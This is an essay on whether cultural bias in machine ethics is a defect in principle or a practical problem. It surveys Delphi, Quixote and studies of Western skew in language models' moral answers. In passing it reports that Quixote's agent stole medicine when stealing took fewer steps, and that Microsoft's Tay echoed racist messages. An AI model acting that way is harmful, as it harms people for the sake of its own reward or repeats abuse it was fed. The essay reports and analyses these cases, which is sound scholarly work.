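# Cultural specificity in machine ethics: an objection in principle or a practical problem?

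## How machines learn ethics from people, and what the cultural objection says

Machine ethics is the attempt to build computer systems that judge or act by moral standards. Examples include a self-driving car that must weigh one risk against another and a chatbot that tells someone whether to forgive a brother. Researchers usually divide these systems into three types, a division that dates from 2005. Top-down systems have a moral theory or a list of rules written into them in advance, bottom-up systems learn from examples, and hybrids combine the two. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) built on that division in a survey that found 48 systems that had been programmed or at least specified in detail.

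Rules are appealing because anyone can read them and argue with them, but Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, called it intractable to write out by hand a comprehensive set of values for anything as complex as the real world. Rules can also conflict. In an example from *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), someone who lies to protect a loved one's feelings breaks a rule against lying but keeps a rule against hurting people, and neither rule settles which should take priority. The paper also raised an ethical objection. It argued that humanity has not agreed on the general principles of morality, so scientists who pick the principles impose their own values on everybody else. To avoid this, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues turned to the judgments of many ordinary people.

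An ethics-learning method is any method that derives a machine's moral standards from human data instead of from rules fixed in advance. This moral data may be judgments, stories, behaviour, ratings or written principles. The people who supply it are the source population, and they live in particular places and grew up with particular customs. Culture here means the values, norms and practices that a social group shares, though whether such groups have clear edges is disputed. Cultural specificity is the dependence of a machine's moral outputs on the culture or cultures of its source population. In its simplest form, the cultural objection is that a machine that learns ethics from Americans learns American standards of right and wrong.

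### Two early systems

Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of the Georgia Institute of Technology presented Quixote in February 2016. They hypothesized in *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016) that a machine able to understand stories could pick up the values tacitly held by the culture that produced them. According to the university's announcement, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), the stories came from an older program, Scheherazade, which gathered plots from crowds of people online. Software then groups sentences that mean roughly the same thing into events, discards sentences that fit no group, and works out the orders in which the events can happen. It arranges the cleaned stories as a tree, in which each full path is one acceptable way to run an errand. A simulated agent earns a reward whenever it moves one event further along a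 path, and events that occur in more of the stories earn more. *Learning from Stories*, by Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, describes a test in which the errand was to bring medicine home from a pharmacy. The researchers wrote the 213 stories for this test themselves. After 200,000 practice runs, the agent fetched money from the bank, tried to get a prescription, and paid. When the researchers deleted the event of withdrawing money, or of buying the drugs, the agent stole, because stealing took fewer steps. The system only rewarded doing what the people in the stories did, and nothing in it marked theft as wrong.

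Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021, was trained more directly, on people's moral verdicts. Jiang and colleagues merged existing datasets into the Commonsense Norm Bank, which holds about 1.7 million examples of moral judgments on everyday situations. The judgments came from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. By the paper's counts, some 87 per cent of the examples derive from a single dataset, Social Chemistry, whose situations came from two Reddit forums, the American advice column *Dear Abby* and a collection of very short stories. The team trained an 11-billion-parameter language model on this material to classify a new situation as good, bad or up to the individual, and to add a short phrase such as "it's rude". On examples it had not seen, its outputs matched the crowdworkers' judgments 92.8 per cent of the time. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language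 model of 2020, matched them 60.2 per cent of the time when given no examples and 82.8 per cent when given thirty. These scores measure agreement with the kind of people who made the dataset, so a model could reach 100 per cent and still be parochial.

Today's general-purpose language models get their moral outputs from several sources. In pretraining, the model learns to predict vast amounts of text, which exposes it to most of the moral opinions that people have written down. Developers then collect human ratings of the model's answers and train it towards the answers that raters prefer. Several developers also write down principles, sometimes at the length of a short book, and train the model to follow them. Training on written principles weakens one of the arguments for Delphi's design, since Jiang and colleagues had claimed that AI could not follow abstract directives in the way humans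 can. The model still has to learn from text and examples what words such as "harm" and "respect" cover, so this is only a partial return to rules. The people who draft the principles are also a source population, usually a very small one.

### The left hand

Delphi returned "it's normal" for the input "eating with your left hand in India or in Sri Lanka", though people in both countries widely regard this as unclean and offensive. Jiang and colleagues reported the error themselves in a section on limitations. They traced it to the crowdworkers, saying the datasets may encode these workers' outlook, and conceded that Delphi mainly reflects the moral compass and social expectations of the 21st-century United States.

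Delphi got some foreign customs right, although nobody had trained it on them. It returned "normal" for greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek in France and "rude" for doing so in Vietnam, and its builders counted both answers as correct. For Qatar it returned "okay", which they counted as false. The model seems to have picked up some information about foreign customs and to fall back on a default where it has none. The default is a home custom, and nothing in the output warns the reader of that. A traveller who saw the sensible answer about Vietnam would have had no reason to doubt the bad one about Sri Lanka.

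This is a minor case, closer to a breach of etiquette than to a serious moral wrong. It is useful because people who agree on every fact about it still disagree about what has gone wrong. The disagreement involves three claims that people often treat as one.

The inheritance claim is that a learned ethics carries the values of its source. In Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), Riedl says that people who tell stories "really cannot help" putting the values they cherish into them. The defect claim is that this inheritance is a fault in the machine. This does not follow from the inheritance claim, and Riedl does not make it; he told Georgia Tech that AI has to take on "the values of a particular society". The permanence claim is that nothing can remove the fault as long as the machine learns from people. This does not follow from the other two claims. Jiang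 and colleagues list Delphi's inherited American expectations among its limitations, but propose extending it to more cultures in future research.

Whether cultural specificity is an objection in principle or a practical problem depends on whether the permanence claim is true. The objection is one in principle if, as long as the machine learns its ethics from people, no improvement in data, method or oversight, however expensive, would remove the defect or reduce it to an acceptable level. If some improvement would, the problem is practical. Replacing the learned ethics with handwritten rules does not count as a remedy, because that gives up the project of having machines learn ethics from people. Someone who expects every machine to stay a little parochial, but thinks people can live with that, is therefore treating the problem as practical.

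Delphi's builders tried a similar repair, though for bias against social groups rather than ignorance of foreign customs. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities and counted how often the model's answers did not affirm that a group had a right. The failure rate was 1.3 per cent. They then gathered about 78,000 queries that the public had typed into Delphi, most of them about gender, race and other identities, had crowdworkers correct the answers, and trained a new version, which had a failure rate of 0.68 per cent. Anyone who thinks the problem is practical can cite this as evidence that better data reduces the defect. But the researchers needed the Universal Declaration to define a failure, and they accepted that even the Declaration may not be acceptable to everyone. A defender of the permanence claim will reply that the repair relied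 on a document instead of a crowd for its values, but people still had to choose which values to use.

### Describing, advising, deciding

How much the cultural objection matters depends on whether a machine is meant to make descriptive claims, about what people think is right, or normative claims, about what is right. Jiang and colleagues illustrate the difference with "people think abandoning babies is bad" and "abandoning babies is bad", and they insist that Delphi makes only descriptive claims. They compare it to the World Values Survey, which has collected the moral views of thousands of people since 1981 without endorsing any of those views.

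If a machine only describes people's moral views, the left-hand answer is an ordinary factual error. Anyone can check it by asking people in India, and more Indian data should fix it. Even without that data, an accurate label would solve much of the problem, because "most Americans in our sample see nothing wrong with this" is true and inoffensive.

Delphi's outputs carried no such label. "It's wrong" and "you shouldn't" are phrased as normative claims, so a visitor to the website could reasonably take them as advice. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that the site added a disclaimer within days of its launch, and soon afterwards a set of terms with three boxes to tick before anyone could ask a question. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that some critics think no disclaimer could be enough, because a machine that distils the majority's answers is already prescribing.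 Advice also raises a question that survey data cannot settle. A left-handed guest at a dinner in Colombo may know what the other guests think and still want to know whether she ought to defer to their opinion. She can ignore an adviser's answer, but the adviser has to answer by somebody's standards, and facts about Sri Lankan opinion don't determine which standards those should be.

Nobody gets that chance with a machine that decides. Quixote's agent pays or steals without consulting anyone. Delphi took on a similar role when Jiang and colleagues used its scores to choose a story-writing model's next sentence, since readers never saw its verdicts. A machine that decides also has to settle on one action, so it cannot just report that opinions differ. Some authors would therefore keep machines from acting on their own wherever people have reached no consensus. Tolmeijer and colleagues answer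 that declining to act is also a moral choice, and that it forgoes whatever good the machine would have done, such as preventing the road accidents that automated cars might prevent. The cultural objection is therefore weakest against machines that describe people's views and strongest against machines that decide. This distinction is harder to apply to current chatbots, because within a few minutes the same system can report what Sri Lankans think, advise the guest, and write to her hosts on her behalf.

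People disagree about whether there is anything for a machine to get right in ethics beyond local opinion. Moral relativism is the view that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to the standards of a culture or a person. A relativist can say that eating with the left hand is wrong in Delhi and acceptable in Denver, and that there is nothing more to find out. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever any culture thinks. A realist can accept that table manners are local and still hold that slavery was wrong even in places where everyone approved of it. If a machine learns ethics from people, a relativist will worry that it applies one group's standards to another group, while a realist will worry that it copies the mistakes of the people it learned from. Jiang and colleagues tried to take no side. They modelled Delphi on a procedure that the philosopher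 John Rawls proposed in 1951, which looks for common patterns in many people's moral judgments. They argued that such a method is useful whether those patterns lead towards moral truth or only sum up what people happen to share.

Views on the left-hand case and others like it fall into roughly four camps. The first holds that cultural specificity is a defect in principle, which no amount of data will fix. The second considers it a practical problem, bad at present but fixable with wider sources and better methods. The third denies that it is a defect, holding that a machine ought to learn the morality of the place where it works and that Delphi's mistake was to apply American manners to a meal in India. The fourth thinks the main question is who may choose the values, which should be settled before any dispute over data.

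## Whether a learned ethics must carry the values of its source

The inheritance claim is that a learned ethics carries the values of the people it came from. This could be true only because engineers have so far failed to prevent it, or it could follow from how these machines learn. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue briefly for the second view in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. They were writing about Delphi, but their argument covers any system that learns the same way.

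### The argument from the training objective

Each example in Delphi's training data pairs a situation, s, with a judgment, j, that somebody made about it. For every situation, the model gives each possible judgment a probability, p(j | s), and training adjusts the model to minimize the cross-entropy loss. Each example adds −log p(j | s) to the loss, an amount that is close to zero when the model gave the person's judgment a high probability and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

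Suppose that a share q of the people sampled call some act wrong and the rest call it acceptable. If the model gives "wrong" the probability p, its average loss on that act is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p). This loss is lowest only when p = q, so the best possible model, by the standard of its training, outputs "wrong" as often as the sampled people did. For any given p, the loss depends only on what people said about the act. Talat and colleagues conclude that such a model can at best give the result of polling the population behind the data at the time of collection.

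If the data come from two groups, and 90 per cent of people in group A but 20 per cent in group B call the act wrong, the model's output depends on each group's share of the data. When group A supplies 80 per cent, the model learns to output "wrong" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. With equal shares the probability is 0.55, and if A supplies only 20 per cent it is 0.34. Many systems return only the most likely answer, which changes from "wrong" to "acceptable" once A's share drops below three sevenths, or about 43 per cent, even though nobody in either group has changed their mind.

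Someone has to choose the mixture, because the loss function does not determine it. Equal shares give the two groups the same weight, but if B has four times as many members as A, each member of A gets four times the weight of each member of B. Also, 0.55 does not describe the opinion of either group.

In practice, often nobody chooses the mixture. All of Delphi's source datasets use judgments from crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Researchers chose that labour market because it was convenient, and the choice determined the proportions. Talat and colleagues found that, where the datasets give any demographic information, the workers overwhelmingly identify as white and American.

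The situations being judged also have a source. Three of the datasets take all or much of their material from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. Even a balanced panel of judges from every country, if shown only those quarrels, would produce a morality fitted to the disputes that people post on Reddit. Talat and colleagues doubt that anyone could work out what a representative sample of morally relevant situations would look like.

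The argument applies only to situations that the data cover well. For a situation unlike any in the data, the output also depends on how the model generalises, which the sampled people did not decide. A model that depends on a population also does not have to agree with its majority, because the data include the dissenters. For example, a model trained on American opinion in 1850 would have put some probability on the abolitionists' answer.

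### Naming the culture, or writing the rules

An engineer's natural response is to add the culture c as an input, so that the model learns p(j | s, c) instead of averaging across groups. In the example, it would then output "wrong" with probability 0.9 for group A and 0.2 for group B, and A's share of the data would no longer matter as long as each group supplied enough. Delphi did something like this whenever an input mentioned France or Vietnam.

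But somebody has to set c. The user can state it, the developer can infer it from a location or language setting, or the model can guess it from the wording of the question. Suppose a woman from group B lives among members of group A and asks whether she may refuse to let her mother-in-law move in. Her passport, her address and her own convictions may each suggest a different c, and data about A and B can't settle which one the model should use. Someone also has to list the possible values of c, which means deciding, for example, whether India is one entry or thirty. Even when c is correctly set to B, the fifth of group B who think the original act wrong get an answer that reflects the majority view in their group.

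If nobody sets c, the model again gives an average, weighting each culture's answer by how strongly the question and the training data suggest that culture. Even a correct label helps only where the model has learned enough about the place. Delphi's input about eating with the left hand did mention India. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a test across 107 countries in which naming the culture in the prompt reduced bias for roughly 71 to 81 per cent of them but not for the rest.

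Conditioning on culture moves the choice of values from whoever mixed the data to whoever sets the label. This is still something of an improvement, because people can see and dispute a label more easily than each culture's share of a dataset.

Hand-written rules also require a choice of values. A programmer who instructs a machine to maximise total welfare has picked one moral theory over its rivals, and the source population is then only the programmer and whoever taught the programmer ethics. A learned ethics can involve the same choice of theory. ETHICS, a dataset by Hendrycks and colleagues that was used to build Delphi, labels its cases under five named schools of ethical thought, so a user can ask a model trained on it to mimic a utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on welfare, or a deontologist, who judges them by duties. In symbols this is p(j | s, t), where the culture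 c is replaced by a theory t that someone has to choose.

A decent reply to this is that geometry also came from particular people in particular places, and nobody thinks worse of it for that. A moral rule can likewise have reasons behind it that anyone can check, whoever first wrote it down. That may well be right, but it concerns whether the rule is justified, not where it came from. Someone defending a verdict that a machine learned from a crowd can give the same reply. A critic who objects to learned ethics merely because it came from particular people has to object to written rules for the same reason.

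### Where the values come in

A chatbot's source population is harder to identify than Delphi's, because each stage of a chatbot's training draws on different people.

The plainest sign that pretraining text matters is a model called Talkie, whose makers trained it only on texts published before 1931. In July 2026 The Economist put questions from the World Values Survey to 25 models. According to the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul, nearly all of them leaned progressive and secular, and the one notable exception was Talkie, which gave significantly more conservative answers. Talkie presumably also differs from the commercial models in size and later training, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the result is what the cross-entropy argument predicts.

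An older experiment suggests the same. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026), a study led by Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney, examined an early version of GPT-3, before OpenAI had added extensive fine-tuning and safety layers. The researchers gave it texts in several languages that expressed particular values, and its output sometimes altered or inverted those values along predictable cultural lines. The language of the pretraining text probably matters here as much as its content. A model trained on a great deal of English and very little Yoruba will answer questions about Nigerians largely from what English speakers have written about them.

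In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) argue that at least one kind of skew begins in post-training, the developers' term for everything after pretraining. They tested seven models from seven laboratories, each before and after post-training. They wrote short accounts of conflicts between two countries, such as one country shooting down a military aircraft that had strayed over its border, and made the model pick the country that acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' names and measured which country the model favoured. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China before post-training and favoured it at odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards. All three Western laboratories' models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese laboratories' models moved towards it.

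This result is striking, but the sample is small. Six of the seven families moved in their maker's direction, which by a simple sign test could happen by chance about one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly pro-Chinese, and one of the seven early versions was already far from neutral. Bladon and Bent also concede that the early versions may have leanings that a forced choice between two answers does not reveal. And siding with a country in a border dispute is not quite the same as holding its values.

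In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) tested one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, at each stage of an openly documented post-training recipe called Tulu 3. The model received a description of a real participant in the World Values Survey, about 60 words on the person's age, country, religion and general outlook, and had to predict that person's answer to a question. Ziaei divided the spread of the predictions within each country by the spread of the real answers, so a ratio of 1 means they varied equally. Before post-training the ratio was 1.22, which means the predictions were somewhat too varied. After the first stage, in which the model learns from example conversations, the ratio was 0.59, while accuracy had risen by less than one percentage point. A gap also opened at this stage between the countries that psychologists call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and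 democratic) and the others.

In Ziaei's data, the ratio hardly moved in the two stages after the example conversations, going to 0.64 and then back to 0.60. *Value Drifts* (2025), which tracked versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 through post-training, likewise found that the example conversations generally establish a model's values and that later training on preferences rarely realigns them. This is somewhat surprising, because training on ratings can push a model towards the majority view among its raters. If 76 per cent of raters prefer the answer "wrong" and training simply maximises the expected rating, the best strategy is to output "wrong" every time, not 76 per cent of the time. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, but the pressure is still towards the majority.

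*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found that the later stages of training did add bias. It measured many sorts of bias, not only cultural ones, in successive versions of an open model called Olmo-3-7B. The bias proportion rose from 35.8 per cent after the example conversations to 46.2 per cent after preference training and 51.5 per cent after a final stage of reinforcement learning. However, what the paper classes as deep bias was mostly in place by the end of pretraining. These studies measured different things in different models, so it would be rash to attribute the bias to a single stage.

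Which stage of training the values come from may not matter much to the cultural objection. The title of Bladon and Bent's paper contrasts humans with data, but post-training data also come from humans, or from models that humans trained. The stages differ in how many people are involved, from the millions who wrote the pretraining text to the few who draft the principles. If the drafters come from the tradition that already dominates the text, their principles are likely to reinforce its skew, and to do so across every topic because principles are general.

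*Value Drifts* also reports that models trained on the same preference data with different algorithms ended up with different values. The source population therefore does not fix the outcome by itself, which bears on the necessity argument. Engineers choose the algorithm, so in a sense they are part of the source too, even though no one collected their moral views.

The language of the question also affects the answer, but inconsistently, and asking in a language does not reliably produce the answer its speakers would give. Bladon and Bent found that the model from the French company Mistral disfavoured France when they asked in English and favoured it when they asked in French. They warn against relying on this result because in English the model put only about 9 per cent of its probability on either of the permitted answers. Switching from English to Chinese had no consistent effect across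 the seven families. Jurnalul describes a study in *Nature* in which answers tended to be closer to official government positions in countries with little press freedom. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) put civic and moral questions to one model in many languages and compared the answers with survey data. The answers varied by language, but they did not preserve the moral differences between countries, and they matched the population best in WEIRD countries.

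### What current models show

The largest comparison with real people is *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, which Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in March 2026. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire on six moral values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people by merit), loyalty, authority and purity. They asked each question ten times and compared the 103,680 answers with those of 90,802 people, after adjusting the human sample to match each country's age and sex profile (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*).

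The models overestimated the moral concern of people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They underestimated concern for purity almost everywhere. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. To test whether asking in English caused the errors, the team surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages and prompted the models in those languages too. The underestimate remained, and it also remained when they used a different theory of morality, with data from 63 countries. One weakness is that the main human sample came from online volunteers, who may be better educated and more worldly than their compatriots.

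The study tests how well the models describe moral views. They were asked what Moroccans think is right, not what is right, so the results measure how well p(j | s, c) works when the user sets c openly and correctly. The models did worst where they probably had the least training text. Misdescribing Moroccan values is different from imposing Western ones, but a machine that underestimates how much Moroccans care about purity will also advise them badly.

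The researchers queried the models in 2024. They write in the Argentine newspaper La Nación that it is still unclear whether newer models, or models trained in languages other than English, show the same pattern. They call the dominance of English and Western text a plausible explanation that still needs direct testing. They also leave open whether the errors appear outside questionnaires.

Tests of newer models suggest that the pattern persists. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) put ten personal dilemmas to Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, covering ten countries and seven languages. It scored 840 responses for how far they favoured the individual over the group, and compared the scores with each country's answers to the World Values Survey. All three models were more individualist than the survey respondents, by an average of 0.76 points on the paper's scale. The gap was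 0.82 for India and 1.85 for Nigeria. The skew was strongest in dilemmas about marriage and gender roles, and reversed in dilemmas about authority at work. Japan was the only country for which the models were too collectivist, apparently because they reproduced an old stereotype of Japan instead of what Japanese people now report. Language again made no consistent difference. Writing in the local language made Claude more collectivist and Gemini more individualist, and had no effect on GPT-5.4.

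Because the audit used dilemmas rather than questionnaire items, it partly answers the psychologists' last question. It also found nearly the same amount of bias in Claude and GPT-5.4, though different companies make them. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) covered more models with a simpler measure. Across 20 of them, the average correlation between the models' moral ratings and those of survey respondents was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for other regions.

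In Ziaei's study, GPT-5.4-mini was given a description of each respondent and predicted 51.0 per cent of answers correctly, while GPT-4o predicted 52.8 per cent. Always giving the most common answer to each question would have scored 52.6 per cent. The most accurate model, a version of Tulu 3 that Ziaei trained further on the survey itself, reached 57.9 per cent. But it kept only 11 per cent of the real spread of opinion in Nigeria, against 70 to 87 per cent in the WEIRD countries, so it gave Nigerian respondents much the same answers. According to the cross-entropy argument, a model can at best mimic the people behind the data, and for many countries current models fall well short of that.

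"Western" describes the skew only loosely. Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, in *Whose Values Prevail?*, agree that language models favour WEIRD populations, but found that the models also represent East Asia and Russia relatively well, and that wealth is the strongest of the five WEIRD traits. The developer's home country is not a reliable guide to a model's values either. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, reports a study that found that models tend to adopt the outlook of the companies and countries behind them. But when the company Transformer Lab compared GPT, Claude, Grok, Llama and Qwen with the World Values Survey, it found signs that they are closer to Canadian than to American values, according to the Canadian outlet The Logic. The direction of the skew has also changed over time. *AI Psychometrics*, which gave a standard moral questionnaire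 to earlier models, found that they put more weight on authority, loyalty and purity than moderate Americans did.

Simple inheritance cannot explain some of The Economist's results. The newspaper placed its 25 models on a map that political scientists use to compare countries, with one axis running from survival to self-expression (roughly, openness to individual rights and diversity) and the other from traditional to secular values. Some models landed beyond Sweden, which is one of the most liberal countries. No blend of national opinion would put a model there, because an average cannot lie outside the range of the countries that went into it, just as no mixture of groups A and B could have produced a figure above 0.9.

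One possible explanation is that the source population doesn't represent any nation, because the people who write most of the text and the example answers are more liberal than the average Swede. Another is that a model exaggerates the majority view when it always gives the most likely answer. If 76 per cent of the source population finds something acceptable and the model outputs "acceptable" every time, it will resemble a country where everybody agrees. Developers may also have aimed for such answers. Each explanation traces the model's position to somebody's views or choices, but none implies that the model represents an existing culture.

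### Doubts about the measurements

All of this assumes that a model's answers to a questionnaire reveal something stable, and there are good reasons to doubt that. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined earlier tests that asked models to choose between two options, and found that changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" shifted the answers. They concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral judgments cannot be upheld.

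Khan and colleagues made a broader criticism in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), which tested five leading models on the instruments researchers use to compare cultures. According to the summary in Nguyen and Ahmad's *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), the instruments failed in three respects. The results were not stable when the format of the test changed. A model's closeness to a culture on some issues did not predict its closeness on others. And prompts did not reliably get a model to adopt a given culture's point of view.

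Nguyen and Ahmad then tried to separate noise from real differences between models. They put the ten questions behind the cultural map to twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers, in 30 wordings that varied the tone and the description of the respondent. They also repeated one wording ten times. For each model and question, they added the variation due to chance to the variation due to wording, and divided the sum by the variation between models. In 49 of 117 cases (42 per cent), the ratio was above 1, meaning that noise exceeded the differences between models. A friendlier or more combative tone could shift one model by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries. Two models could not be placed on the map because they refused to answer questions such as whether homosexuality or abortion is justifiable.

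This weakens any claim that one chatbot is Dutch and another Danish, but it does less damage to the claim that the models share a lean. The ratio divides by the differences between models, so it would be high if twelve models all gave much the same liberal answer. Under neutral wording, every model that Nguyen and Ahmad could place, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four models from Chinese developers, landed in the self-expressive half of the map. Random noise would have scattered them over both halves. A systematic flaw in the questionnaire could still have pushed them all the same way, and both of the unusual tones did push the models, on average, further towards the self-expressive and secular corner.

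Johnson (2026) takes the doubt furthest in *Measuring the Machine*. She argues that a model has no hidden answer for a survey to reveal, and that the prompt helps produce the value it is supposed to measure. In 2022, Google's PaLM model answered a question about religion differently depending on whether the wording was how important or how unimportant religion was. If she is right, asking which values a model "has" is slightly the wrong question, and researchers should report the whole range of outputs across many wordings. This would make the source harder to identify, but the outputs would still depend on it, because the range of possible outputs and the odds of each come from training.

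The coordinates of any single model on the cultural map deserve very little trust. The claim that current models fit rich Western populations better than African and Middle Eastern ones is better supported. The same pattern appears in comparisons with real respondents, in local languages, under two theories of morality and in open-ended dilemmas, and these methods do not all share the map's weaknesses.

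### Which necessity

The training argument establishes that if a machine learns its moral standards from people, its outputs necessarily depend on which people, in what proportions, and on who labelled the data and how. Changing the shares in the example changed the answer, and no setting of the shares made the answer independent of them. Better data cannot remove that dependence, because they would still come from particular people.

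A learned ethics depends on its source, but its values need not be Western. Western values came from a particular mixture of text, workers and employees, and Talkie and the older models show that other mixtures give other results. A learned ethics also need not be a faithful copy of its source, since current models misdescribe many of the people they are supposed to represent and blur the differences among the rest. Every ethics that a machine could use, including a hand-written one, has come from someone. Anyone who thinks this dependence condemns the project therefore needs to explain what is wrong with it, beyond the fact that it exists.

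## The view that cultural specificity is a defect in principle

Talat and colleagues hold that any language model that passes moral judgments is "unsafe at any accuracy". If they are right, collecting more data, the usual response to a bad output, would not solve the problem. Delphi would still be a mistake even if it knew the table manners of every country.

Critics have at least five arguments for conclusions of this kind, and often conflate them. They argue that approval doesn't make an act right, that a machine built to predict moral verdicts ends up issuing them, that an average of opinions can't replace debate, that nobody has a standard for scoring a machine's ethics, and that a machine with one culture's morality, if used worldwide, imposes that morality on everyone else.

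Not all of these arguments are about culture. One way to tell which are is to consider a world with a single culture, where people share customs and broad values but still disagree about particular cases, as members of one family do. If an argument against learned ethics works equally well in that world, it is not an objection to cultural specificity, even if its supporters illustrate it with foreign customs. It may still be a good objection to machines that learn ethics from people.

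### Approval and rightness

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) distinguishes two meanings of "values". The word can mean what people find desirable, which researchers can discover by watching and asking them. It can also mean principles about what people ought to do, which the paper argues no amount of watching and asking will yield. No valid argument leads from purely descriptive premises to a conclusion about what is right. For example, "few people are honest" doesn't imply that dishonesty is ethical. Philosophers call this mistake the naturalistic fallacy, or deriving an "ought" from an "is". A larger sample does not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of what people approve of.

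An engineer can make the inference valid by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect the preferences and values observed in humans. But Kim and colleagues think this premise is plainly false, since most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery. The engineer could then reasonably remove the bad behaviour from the data, but the standard for deciding which behaviour is bad would come from the engineer, not from the data.

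The paper gives two examples of machines that learned by imitating people. Microsoft's chatbot Tay was designed to learn conversation from Twitter users, and when some of them sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it replied with similar ones. A robotic wheelchair learned to keep to the right by observing pedestrians. The wheelchair turned out better because its designers had picked better-behaved people for it to imitate. The paper suggests that it might have learned to jostle people if it had been trained on a crowded New York street.

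Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, make a similar point about sampling. Researchers who ask the public whom a driverless car should hit, but exclude sadists, must already know roughly what is good. The paper compares this with chess, where a program can learn by copying grandmasters without being told what counts as winning. That works because grandmasters earned their title by winning games, whereas ethics has no comparable test for identifying the people worth copying.

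Both papers apply the argument to the Moral Machine, a website from the MIT Media Lab that has collected tens of millions of answers to dilemmas about driverless cars. Researchers have used the answers to infer how much weight people in each region give to a victim's age or sex. Kim and colleagues accept this as a summary of preferences but object to building the preferences into a car. In their view, the results are "bad anthropology", because the scenarios left out race and ethnicity and so missed a widespread prejudice, and also bad ethics, because nobody has evaluated the preferences that remain. People's answers can also conflict. Génova and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which people favoured cars that save the most lives, even if that means sacrificing the passengers, but preferred to ride in one that protects its passengers.

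I think the best reply is that people's judgments are evidence of what is right, not what makes it right.

The philosopher W. D. Ross compared the moral convictions of thoughtful, educated people to the sense-perceptions from which natural science starts. Perceptions don't entail scientific theories either, yet scientists learn from them. On this view, a large body of moral verdicts is fallible evidence, and leaving out the sadists is like discarding a faulty thermometer. Kim and colleagues answer that nobody can tell whose convictions are reliable without first identifying the right principles in some other way. The thermometer comparison does have a weakness here, because scientists usually identify a faulty thermometer by its disagreement with the others, and the same test would have rejected the convictions of the first abolitionists.

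The argument therefore refutes the view that approval proves a verdict right, but it does not show that learned verdicts are usually wrong. Kim and colleagues accept that parents successfully teach children by rewarding good behaviour, and deny only that this training is ethical reasoning. A machine trained this way might act well without having any justification for its actions.

Delphi's builders now concede much of this. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) write that they released their data "without necessarily endorsing the correctness" of its judgments, and they accept that a model built only on a crowd's opinions will pick up the crowd's shared prejudices. Their remedy again comes from Rawls, who later amended the procedure that had inspired Delphi into a method called reflective equilibrium. In it, people adjust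 their principles to fit their considered judgments, but also give up judgments that conflict with principles of justice. They say that Delphi supplies only the judgments, and they report two experiments in adding principles from above. Kim and colleagues would presumably ask where those principles come from. Taking them from another survey would repeat the fallacy, while taking them from elsewhere would mean that the machine no longer learns all of its ethics from observing people.

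This argument does not depend on there being more than one culture. If everyone on earth approved of slavery, it would not follow that slavery was right, so the argument applies to a perfectly representative world sample as much as to a sample of Americans. A second culture would be useful, because learning that other people condemn what we approve of is a good reason to check our own view.

### From prediction to prescription

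The builders' main defence in 2021 was that Delphi only describes what people think. Talat and colleagues argue that the builders cannot use this defence, because a moral judgment ranks some possible states of the world above others, so a system that generates such judgments creates and reinforces norms, whatever its makers intend. They add that if the builders had aimed to describe, they should have compared Delphi with the established ways of finding out what people believe, such as surveys, ethnographies and behavioural experiments. Instead the builders wrote of a "moral textbook" for machines, which a purely descriptive model would not require. The 2025 article still calls for teaching AI systems with moral textbooks.

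Some writers also treated Delphi as more than a survey. According to Carnegie Council, its makers initially billed it as a "moral machine". Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* described it as making "moral pronouncements" and raised the question of whether an AI could serve as a moral guide if people trusted it enough.

The wording of Delphi's outputs adds to the problem because it does not distinguish between kinds of objection. Delphi returned "you shouldn't" both for drinking coffee while pregnant, where the objection is medical, and for drinking coffee as a Mormon, where it is religious. It returned "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but hardly immoral. Jiang and colleagues defend their broad collection of judgments by citing psychologists who find no coherent distinction between moral norms and social conventions. That may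 justify including judgments about table manners, but not about allergies.

Still, Talat and colleagues go too far when they say that providing ethical judgments is normative regardless of context. Their argument does not apply to a verdict clearly labelled as a report of local opinion. The 2025 article partly adopts this kind of labelling by describing Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgments of US participants. But it also recommends Delphi as a component of larger AI systems, where other software receives the verdict and nobody reads the label.

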